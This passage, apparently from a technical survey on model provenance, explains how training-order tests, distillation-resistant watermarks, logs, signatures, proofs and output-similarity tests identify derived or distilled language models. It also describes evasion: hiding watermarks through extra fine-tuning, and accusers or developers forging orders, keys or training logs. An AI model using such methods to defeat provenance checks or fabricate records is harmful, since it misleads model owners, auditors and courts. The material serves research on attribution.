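| Existing text, compared using retrained copies | 640 tokens | Median p-value of 0.0014 for an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights |

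(The passage counts in the first row come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives them as numbers of tokens, which would be far fewer.)

The researchers tested six unrelated models against the Pythia orders, and all had p-values above 0.1. The order of the data that a Pythia model saw in its first 70,000 training steps was still detectable after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−66</sup>. The researchers estimated that testing a commercial model would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

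However, the test missed some models that did share a history. A Pythia model fine-tuned on financial text had a p-value of 0.64. It and the two other worst cases had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, and Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that their developers would have escaped detection only by damaging the models. Even so, a high p-value does not prove that two models are independent. The test that uses existing text and retrained copies was easier to defeat. In experiments with very small models, it lost its power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

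A low p-value shows a connection to a training order, which models can have in common without sharing weights. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of four sizes on data in the same order, and they all correlated with that order, although networks of different sizes cannot start from the same weights. An owner who uses a new random order for every run avoids this problem.

### Marks that survive distillation

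Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models made by changing the original model's weights. A distilled model learns only from the original's replies, so the original's owner has more to gain from marking those replies.

One method uses a secret key and the last two tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red halves, so the division changes as the text goes on. The teacher model slightly favours green tokens, and a student trained on its replies picks up some of this preference. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it many different contexts and counts how often its next token is green. A model that never learned from marked text should choose green about half the time, because the random key is unrelated to its habits.

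Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate an upper limit for the p-value:

*p* = e<sup>−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²</sup>

Here *n* is the number of contexts and *g* is the share of green tokens. If 55% of the tokens are green in 1,000 contexts, the p-value is at most 0.007. If only 51% are green, reaching the same bound takes 25,000 contexts.

An ordinary green-list mark raises the probability of every green word equally, including words a student would rarely use. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the unknown student to choose which words to favour. If the stand-in gives a word probability *q*, and gives all the green words together probability *L*, the method adjusts the word's score in proportion to *q*(1 − *L*) if it is green and −*qL* if it is red. For example, if the stand-in gives 50% to one green word, 10% to another and 40% to a red word,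 the adjustments are +0.20, +0.04 and −0.24, so the mark mostly affects words the student is likely to learn.

To test this, the researchers had a teacher model solve 7,473 school maths problems, then trained 100 students on marked solutions and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic version, the student came from a different family of models than the stand-in, and the tester saw only the student's output, not its training data. At a threshold that produced no false positives, the new method detected 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the ordinary green-list mark. No false positives among 100 unmarked students is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a serious accusation would need a stricter threshold, which would detect fewer marked students.

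These marks also make the teacher less accurate. In that comparison, the marked teachers solved 67% and 66% of the problems, and stronger versions of the new mark lowered accuracy to 52% and then to about 40%. Xu and colleagues expect companies to mark only their replies to customers they suspect of distillation. But the mark becomes harder to detect if the student also learns from unmarked replies.

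A small 2026 experiment suggests that marks can become much weaker when a student model is trained only on its teacher's text, which is usually all that customers of commercial chatbots receive. Independent researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that whenever certain neurons were active, the probabilities of 256 chosen tokens shifted up or down in a secret pattern. They then distilled this model into the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared the true pattern with 1,000 random ones. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities clearly showed the pattern. For a student trained only on the teacher's text, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after a correction for what the unmarked teacher did anyway, and neither met the researchers' threshold.

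### Marks that do not change the teacher's probabilities

Some newer marks change only the source of the random numbers that the software uses to choose words. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most common version works. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to give every candidate word a number *R* between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. It then calculates *R*<sup>1/*p*</sup> for each word, where *p* is the model's probability for that word, and picks the word with the highest result. Over many contexts, it picks each word at the rate given by the model's probabilities.

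Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%. The software picks whichever has the higher *R*, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. The numbers for words in unmarked text average 1/2. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers for a long text and check whether their average is closer to 2/3 or 1/2. When only one word is possible, the software has to pick it whatever its number is, so that word provides no evidence. Code and factual statements contain more such words than essays do, so their marks are weaker.

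In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether a student has learned from text marked in this way. The owner has the teacher answer a set of questions with the true key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys never used with customers. For each set of answers, the owner calculates how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more probable. The owner does the same for the suspect's answers, and removes the changes that unrelated models' answers also produce. If the suspect's changes resemble those for the true key more closely than those for any decoy, the p-value is 1/1,000. As with the training order, this is valid because an unrelated model's changes are no more likely to resemble those for the true key than those for any decoy.

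The researchers distilled 1,200 students with 24 different designs from one marked teacher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The test has two weaknesses that matter in a dispute. First, it works only on the subject that the student learned from the teacher. For students trained on maths, it did little better than chance on code and conversation. Second, a developer can hide the mark with more training. After the researchers fine-tuned the students on unmarked reasoning text, the test detected 3% of them at a threshold where chance alone would give 5%. The extra training also improved the students' maths, so a developer who hid the mark this way would lose no performance, unlike the developers who escaped the training-order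 test.

Distillation does not require the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), student models acquired a mark from a teacher that gave them only numerical scores.

### Foresight and public text

One objection to planted marks is that the owner must plan ahead. A company that released an unmarked model in 2024 cannot mark the replies that model already gave. The objection is weaker for training order, since most developers shuffle their data anyway and only need to have kept a record of the resulting order.

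It is also becoming weaker for marked text. Anthropic is adding a mark to future Claude models to comply with European law, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark applies worldwide to models launched in the EU after August 2, 2026, and Anthropic plans to add it to older models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the same European code on marking, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?*. The marks are meant to help people recognise AI-generated text, but Chang and colleagues found that their test for distillation also works with SynthID.

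For now, only the companies can use most of these marks, because they keep their keys and detectors private, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic has said it will offer a detection service that would let outsiders check whether a passage carries Claude's mark. The service could expose a company that secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, because the replies would be Claude's own words and carry the mark at full strength.

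A more serious objection is that a mark can reach a model through public text, which includes many chatbots' replies. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) therefore describes a positive test as evidence that a model was exposed to marked text. Such a test does not show how the text reached the model.

The amount of marked text needed for detection provides a partial reply. Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of a student's training examples were marked, but it detected over 90% of students when 75% were. A positive result from this test therefore suggests that the student learned from a lot of marked text, at least in the subject tested. This reply applies only to tests that miss small amounts of marked text, and Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work in which a different test succeeded with only 5% of the training text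 marked. Chang and colleagues' percentages also may not apply to a model trained on much of the web, because they come from fine-tuning sets of only 1,900 examples.

A company can answer this objection better by using different keys for different customers. If it uses one key only for replies to a suspicious account, and a competitor's model later produces text carrying that key's mark, the mark is unlikely to have come from ordinary public text unless the account's owner published the replies. Claude's mark does not work this way, since Anthropic says it contains nothing that could identify a user.

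Even a key used for only one account would not show what the developer intended. A company might have bought a dataset from a contractor without knowing that it contained a competitor's replies. An investigator needs contracts, messages and account records to find out who knew what.

### Logs, signatures, training proofs and attestation

Access logs record which account sent each request, when, and what reply it received. They can show that an account collected millions of replies on a particular subject, and payment details or network addresses may connect the account to a company, but none of this shows that anyone trained a model on the replies. Logs require little extra work because providers already keep them for billing and security, although storing customers' conversations for longer makes them less private. Outsiders have to trust the provider's description of what the logs contain.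 Anthropic's 2026 accusations of distillation rely on this kind of record.

A digital signature on a model file shows that the file has not changed since the holder of a particular secret key signed it. The developer's software computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and signs it with the key. If an independent timestamping service dates the signature, it also shows that the file existed by that date. Signing takes very little computing, and the tools are widely available in 2026. Anthropic uses a similar technique for images, attaching a signed note that Claude made or processed them. But a signature doesn't show how the developer produced the weights. Someone who stole a model could sign it too, though the original developer's signature might have an earlier date.

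Training proofs aim to show mathematically that a stated training run produced certain weights. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle do this without revealing the weights or the data, so a sceptic would only have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call it "prohibitively expensive" to prove the full training process for large language models. In their system, the developer instead commits to a fixed set of weights and proves that the finished model has a property an auditor has specified. For the operations they tested, a proof took about 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. The proof does not cover the training run, so it cannot establish the model's history. Leaving out the run also makes the system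 practical, because proving time does not grow with the length of training.

Repeating the training is a less elegant alternative. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, using details published by its developer, Ai2. They used the same random seed and data, except that they replaced selected passages with their own documents. The official model therefore shows how theirs would have behaved without those documents, a comparison that Zhang, Das and colleagues considered impossible for commercial models. The documents made a measurable difference, and 89% of the average effect remained after the full official post-training. Anyone with enough computing power can do this for an open model of this size, but doing it for the largest commercial models would require the developer's cooperation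 and a huge budget.

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor. The processor uses the key to sign a statement of which program it is running. If that program records hashes of the training data, the starting weights and the finished weights, the signed statement can link the finished weights to the data and weights used to produce them. This takes far less computation than a mathematical proof, because the processor runs the training program almost normally. But an outsider has to trust the manufacturer, the program and the physical security of the machine, which the suspect may own. As of 2026, some processors used for AI can produce such statements, mainly so that cloud customers can check that their data is safe. Attesting an entire training run is harder, because it involves thousands of processors and may last for months. Attestation also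 cannot establish the history of a model that was trained without it.

### Records kept by interested parties

In most disputes, one of the parties kept the records. An accuser could invent a training order by sorting passages by the probability the suspect model assigns to them, and the test would then find a perfect correlation. An accuser could also try 1,000 keys on an innocent model and report only the best result, which would typically have a p-value of about 0.001. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that an accused developer can cheat too, by forging a training log that leaves out a text the model did learn from.

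Owners can prevent the first two kinds of fraud by publishing a hash of the training order or the key before the suspect model exists. The hash reveals nothing useful about the original, but a different order or key would not match it. A court or auditor could then check the original under confidentiality. Developers who want to keep some training data private could disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest. The accused has less reason to prepare evidence in advance, so a forged log is harder to rule out unless the law or a contract requires developers to register their records during training.

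Investigators can also check some records against the model. According to EleutherAI's documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's behaviour did not correlate with the order of the data in that version, but did correlate with the order in the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10<sup>−60</sup>). They concluded that the model was probably mislabelled.

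## How alike separately trained models become

Most models carry no planted mark that an outsider can check, and few developers publish their training records, so investigators usually have to rely on similarities that nobody planted. To measure how often these arise without shared weights or copying, researchers can compare open models whose developers have published the training data.

### Same data, different weights

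In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 open-weight models from nine families. They gave each model 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and listed the 20 tokens it ranked most likely to come next. They fixed these prompts before calculating any similarities, so they could not have picked ones that made the method look good.

The overlap between two lists is the number of tokens on both, divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 have 10 tokens in common, they contain 30 different tokens, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The score for a pair of models is the average overlap over all the prompts.

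Some overlap has nothing to do with the prompt. Two models with the same vocabulary that both favour common words will share a few tokens even if one is completing a sentence about Burkina Faso and the other a line of code. Wu and colleagues estimated this overlap for each pair of models by comparing lists from 200 mismatched pairs of prompts, then subtracted it to get a corrected score.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
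|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

An overlap of 0.48 means that two lists of 20 share about 13 tokens, while 0.22 means that they share about seven. (These lists come from a layer near the end of the network. Lists from the final output separated related from unrelated models slightly better.)

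The three Pythia models in the first row differ in size and share no weights, but they were trained on the same text in the same order. They were the most similar group in the table, more alike on average than the models in the second row, which inherited weights. A high overlap therefore does not prove that models inherited weights.

The difference between those two rows is unreliable, because each contains only three pairs and the correction reduces the gap to 0.02. DeepSeek had also changed the fine-tuned models a lot by training them on replies from its R1 model, and their individual scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.57. Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version scored 0.81, far above any Pythia pair. So an ordinary fine-tuned model can resemble its parent more than shared data alone would explain, but heavy retraining can reduce the resemblance to a level that shared data also produces.

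GPT-2 and OPT, which OpenAI and Meta trained separately on overlapping web text, scored 0.40, about the same as the average fine-tuned pair. Wu and colleagues use this example to illustrate a proof that no score calculated from outputs can distinguish two histories that produce the same outputs. The proof is correct, but the example is weaker than they suggest, because two pairs can have the same score but different lists, and a more detailed comparison might still distinguish them.

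The Pythia models share a developer, a training method and a tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens), any of which might have made them alike. Wu and colleagues therefore compared them with other models trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile. GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project at the same organisation, had a corrected overlap of 0.43 with the Pythia models at the final output, as high as they had with one another. RWKV, which is not a transformer, also reached 0.43. Cerebras-GPT, which has a different developer, tokeniser and training method, reached 0.35, while pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15. The lower figure for Cerebras-GPT may partly reflect its tokeniser, because models that split the same word differently produce strings that don't match.

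The order of the training data made no detectable difference to the overlap. Pythia models of different sizes had an overlap of 0.463 when they saw the data in the same order and 0.462 when they did not. Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect training order because they looked for tiny differences in probability across many thousands of passages.

The similarity also appeared before the models had learned many facts. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25, although the right answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. The overlap peaked at 0.43 after 5.6% of training and ended at 0.34. The models had learned too few right answers for those to explain the early overlap, so shared training text is a better explanation.

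Another possibility is that all models are alike early in training, whatever text they are trained on. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. The models were most alike after about 256 training steps, when their predictions mostly reflected how common each word is and ignored the context. The correction in TokenPrint should remove this similarity, because it would also appear between mismatched prompts. But Wu and colleagues did not compare the early Pythia models with models trained for equally long on different text, which would have been a better test.

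Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method could find a model's parent. For each of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen or Llama models on R1's replies, they ranked 33 candidates by overlap. The true parent came first once and second four times. In the four misses, the parent's chat version came first twice, another model trained on R1's replies once, and a newer Qwen model once. When they removed the true parent from the list, a model from the parent's developer still came first in all five cases. The ranking can therefore narrow the search to related models, but the top candidate need not be the parent, or even an ancestor.

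Wu and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, for its first token on each prompt. A Llama model trained on R1's replies matched DeepSeek-V3's most common choice 79% of the time, up from 69% before that training. Distillation thus made the student more like its teacher's family, although they shared no weights. But Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the five students, matched DeepSeek-V3 86% of the time, more often than any student tested. The researchers could detect the Llama model's increase from 69% to 79% only because they had its starting model for comparison.

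### Shared mistakes

Several studies have counted how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used answers from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

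Having the same developer explained little of this agreement. After an adjustment for accuracy, it raised agreement by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard. The regression for that leaderboard implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that this would rise to 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate.

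One pair was far outside this range. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got the same 3,000 or so questions wrong, about 22% of the total, and chose the same option on 99.87% of them. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. It would be surprising if shared training text explained this much agreement, so the result is a good reason to look for a direct link, though it doesn't show what kind of link.

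Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same connection with ability among 130 models. They grouped the models into five levels of performance and compared each model only with those from other developers at its own level, to reduce the influence of distillation and continued training. Their measure asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two models achieve:

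κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is about 0.39. The full version of κ also uses the probability a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues found that κ rose strongly with ability, and that question difficulty explained little of the rise. Their design can't completely rule out distillation, because a developer may also train on a competitor's outputs.

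This calculation assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dropped that assumption. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to give the same wrong answer to each question. Agreement on errors still exceeded chance, with an average κ of roughly 0.14 across ten benchmarks. This adjusted figure is more useful to an investigator than the raw one because it excludes mistakes that nearly every model tends to make.

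Tieman and Markou then asked which pairs had the largest remainder. Pairs whose open-ended replies were most similar in meaning shared no more errors than pairs whose replies were least similar. They also measured similarity by compressing two replies into one file, which saves more space if the replies contain the same sequences of characters. After allowing for how often each character occurred, κ was 0.167 for the pairs most alike on this measure and 0.086 for those least alike. Shared habits of wording are therefore a better sign of shared errors than similar ideas are.

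The newest models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, with an error correlation of 0.56. Sharing a developer again made little difference. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open models. Adjusting for how hard the smaller models found each case barely changed the results, and Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause of the shared errors.

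One possible cause is a faulty answer key. If 3% of the key were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, judges this accurate would still have an error correlation of about 0.3, because they would all be marked wrong on the same cases. But faulty keys don't explain every such result. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, and the correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possible mistakes, but removing them made little difference. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

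People make correlated errors too, but few of these studies measure them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, but a fair comparison would need people to answer the same 568 questions. When something unlikely happens, most sensible forecasters will have been wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on which questions are asked.

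### Open-ended answers

Different models can give similar replies even to questions with no correct answer, which should leave them more room to differ. Jiang and colleagues put 100 such questions to 25 models and compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between two models' replies to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Replies to different questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

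That baseline is too easy to beat, because any two relevant replies to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of replies to the same question exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than there first appeared to be.

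Neither study has human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The river metaphor is ancient, so models that repeat it may only reflect what people write. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found models' replies to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's replies did.

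In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) traced the metaphors that models use most back to pretraining. They had base models, which have not been trained as assistants, complete metaphors after the words "Sure! Happy to help."

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
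| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

All three models favoured the same image for doubt and for language, although different developers had trained them. A match on nostalgia would be better evidence of a connection, because the models' favourite images for it differed.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to change these preferences in Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning. When they added one example of a metaphor the model already favoured, the model often used that metaphor much more. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it. This suggests that an odd image shared by two models is unlikely to come from a single example in their fine-tuning data. The experiment used one small model and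 about 1,000 training examples, so the numbers may be quite different for commercial models.

### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that because models all learn about the same world, their activations approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. They found that larger vision and language models measure the distance between things in increasingly similar ways. For instance, if a vision model's activations for a cat are closer to those for a dog than to those for a lorry, a language model's activations for the words should show the same pattern. If the hypothesis is right, two models with no shared history can have similar activations because both are good.

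Later tests gave mixed results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) checked how much similarity would arise by chance. Models can score higher merely because they are larger, or because they have more layers and researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. According to the summary of the results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), once the researchers compared the scores with those for shuffled data, the tendency for similarity to increase with model size largely disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement of activations. It remained on measures that compare only each item's nearest neighbours in the two models.

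Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend because of how it treats the best match among layers. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question. Whichever side is right about that, the agreement about nearest neighbours already makes similar activations doubtful evidence of a common origin.

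How alike separately trained models appear depends on what researchers compare. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention each token in a document receives. Agreement was 0.97 between base models and their chat versions, 0.82 between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, and 0.76 between models with different developers, data and tokenisers. The documents were longer for the seed comparison, so the last two figures are not strictly comparable. But sharing all the training data seems to add little agreement on this measure, whereas in TokenPrint it more than doubled the overlap.

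### Shared data, shared task and text by other models

These similarities could arise without shared weights or deliberate copying. The models may have been trained on the same human text or been given the same task, or their training data may include text written by other models.

To isolate the effect of shared data, researchers need models that different makers trained on the same text. TokenPrint's comparisons of models trained on the Pile come closest. The Pile dates from 2020, before chatbots' replies were common on the web, so imitation of chatbots cannot explain why these models are alike. Wu and colleagues also found that a gap in factual knowledge between two models was useless on its own for telling whether they shared a lineage, so ability can't account for the pattern they observed.

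Other studies infer shared data from less evidence. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four model families made similar errors about 300 writing systems and attributed this to web text, which it considered the only important thing they had in common. But all four also learned to predict text, and newer models may have learned from one another's replies.

When failures depend mainly on the question, the shared task explains their similarity better than a shared history does. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems assessed 32 difficult medical cases. Pairs of systems received the same pass or fail verdict 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same barely visible second fracture. Researchers could test whether the task explains such errors by giving the same cases to doctors, who are trained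 differently. If doctors missed the fracture too, the models' shared error would be very weak evidence of a shared history.

Text written by other models is the hardest cause of similarity to isolate, because developers now add it on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) trained models on mixtures containing 10% to 90% synthetic text and got the best results at 60% to 80%. Synthetic text also reduced the variation in benchmark scores between repeated training runs by a factor of up to 2.5. The study compared scores, not individual answers, so it does not show how much more often the models would agree. A direct test would be to train the same design with and without replies from a particular chatbot, then count how many of that chatbot's unusual phrases each version used. For an existing model, an investigator can at least check whether a shared phrase appears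 in text from before 2022.

### The probability of a chance match

All three causes raise *p*, the probability that an unrelated model would give the same answer, and so reduce the likelihood ratio for a common origin. If models chose randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, each identical wrong answer could multiply the odds of a common origin by up to 3. At the observed agreement rate of 60%, it could multiply them by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. For two accurate models that agree on 74% of the questions they both get wrong, the maximum is about 1.4. Twenty independent identical errors could multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion under the random assumption, but by only about 27,000 at 60% and about 400 at 74%.

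These figures are averages, but an investigator needs *p* for each question, measured on control models that match the suspect in both ability and training text. Weak controls will make two strong models look connected, as the correlation of 0.07 between leading and smaller models shows.

Comparing predictions for rare words is one way to keep *p* low. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiment, models that differed only in their random seed made similar predictions by the end of training for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start, even though the models were trained on the same text. So if two models make similar predictions for many rare words, shared data is a less convincing explanation than it would be for common words. But the largest model in that experiment had only 410 million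 weights, and larger models converged more, so *p* for rare words may be considerably higher in a modern chatbot.

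## How accurately tests on outputs identify related models

An investigator who knows how often unrelated models agree can look for agreement above that level. Several research groups have built tests based on this idea and tried them on models whose history is public. The tests serve different purposes, and a test that works well for one purpose may fail for another.

Some tests identify which model from a given list a service is running, which helps a customer check that a reseller supplies the model it advertises. Others look for models derived from another model. Detecting distillation is a separate problem, because a student model may resemble its teacher only on the subjects that the teacher's replies covered.

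### A test for derived models

The test by Nikolić and colleagues, introduced earlier, looks for derived models and needs only the suspect's replies. When nobody has named a possible parent in advance, an investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of candidate parents and a set of control models.
2. Draw random short prompts without obvious continuations.
3. Send each prompt to the suspect and to every candidate and control, and record the first token of each reply. If the suspect's service picks tokens at random, repeat the prompt and use the most frequent token.
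4. For each candidate and control, calculate μ, its match rate with the suspect.
5. Find the model with the highest μ. If it is a control, stop and report no parent.
6. Otherwise, compare its μ with that of every other model. Report it as the parent only if it is ahead in every comparison by more than luck would explain.

Each comparison in the last step risks a false positive, and the risks add up. The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps the total risk at 5%. With *m* comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/*m*, the next smallest at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to the largest, which must be at most 0.05.

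Suppose that a single candidate matches the suspect on 46% of 1,000 prompts, and that there are three controls. These match rates are invented:

| Control | Match with the suspect | p-value for the candidate's lead | Highest p-value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | about 10<sup>−13</sup> | 0.017 |
| B | 38% | 0.00014 | 0.025 |
| C | 42% | 0.036 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are low enough, so the investigator reports the candidate as the parent. The result depends on control C, because the other two controls match the suspect much less often. With only 500 prompts, the p-value for C would be 0.10 and the investigator would report no parent. The investigator would also report no parent with 1,000 prompts if C matched the suspect on 45% of them. Distinguishing 46% from 45% would take about 13,000 prompts, and a gap that small could easily come from similar training data.

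Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The models had 30 million to 4 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial chatbots. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test reported were correct (its precision), and the test found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models (its recall).

For models with fewer than 1 billion weights, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts revealed small, real similarities that did not result from one model being derived from another.

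The choice of controls had a much larger effect. The researchers normally used all the pretrained models in each collection as controls, including 57 for the smaller models. When they used only four, chosen at random, precision for the smaller models fell below 10%. That collection included models specialised for areas such as medicine or code, and four random controls rarely gave these a fair baseline. The larger models were all general-purpose, and precision with four random controls was still 55%.

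The true parent had the highest match rate for 93% of the larger derived models and 89% of the smaller ones. In TokenPrint, the true parent ranked first for only one of five heavily retrained models, so the test may do worse when developers have changed a model a lot. Precision rises to nearly 100% when an accuser names one parent in advance, because a false positive can then occur only if the test selects a wrong model and that model is the one named.

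### Prompt formats and distinctive mistakes

Zhang and colleagues retested this method alongside their own, Stemma, on 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated pairs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

The method by Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.556, mainly because of the format of the prompts. Chat models usually receive a question with markers that show who is speaking, while base models receive plain text, so the two models in a pair often had different inputs. When the researchers sent plain text to every model, the AUC rose to 0.988. Someone investigating a commercial chatbot usually cannot remove the markers, so they should compare the chatbot with models that receive prompts in a similar format.

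Stemma is less sensitive to format because it uses multiple-choice questions and ignores the wording of the replies. It checks for the original model's distinctive mistakes. To find 40 of these, the researchers asked the original model 3,000 exam questions several times each, with the options in a different order each time, and checked how confident it was in its answers.

Even with mixed formats, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones. In a second experiment that varied the hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the use of retrieved documents, it detected 93.5%. The 1% figure is imprecise because 1% of 672 pairs is fewer than seven pairs. Choosing the questions requires the original model's probabilities, which its owner has but an outsider may not.

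*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) also compares final answers, but alters each prompt so that the owner's model gives a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspect model gives it too. The method's average AUC across four model families was 0.986.

### Family trees and signatures

Biologists can measure how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each variant of a gene is in both. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied the same formula to language models, treating prompts as genes and tokens as their variants:

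*S* = Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub> / √(Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>² × Σ *P*<sub>2</sub>²)

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two models give to a token, and each sum covers all the tokens for all the prompts. Suppose the only prompt is "The cat slept on the". If the first model continues with "mat" 80% of the time and "sofa" 20%, while the second chooses each word half the time, *S* is 0.5 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86. Two models with the same probabilities score 1, and two that never choose the same token score 0. The researchers estimated the probabilities by sending each of 128 prompts to each model 32 times.

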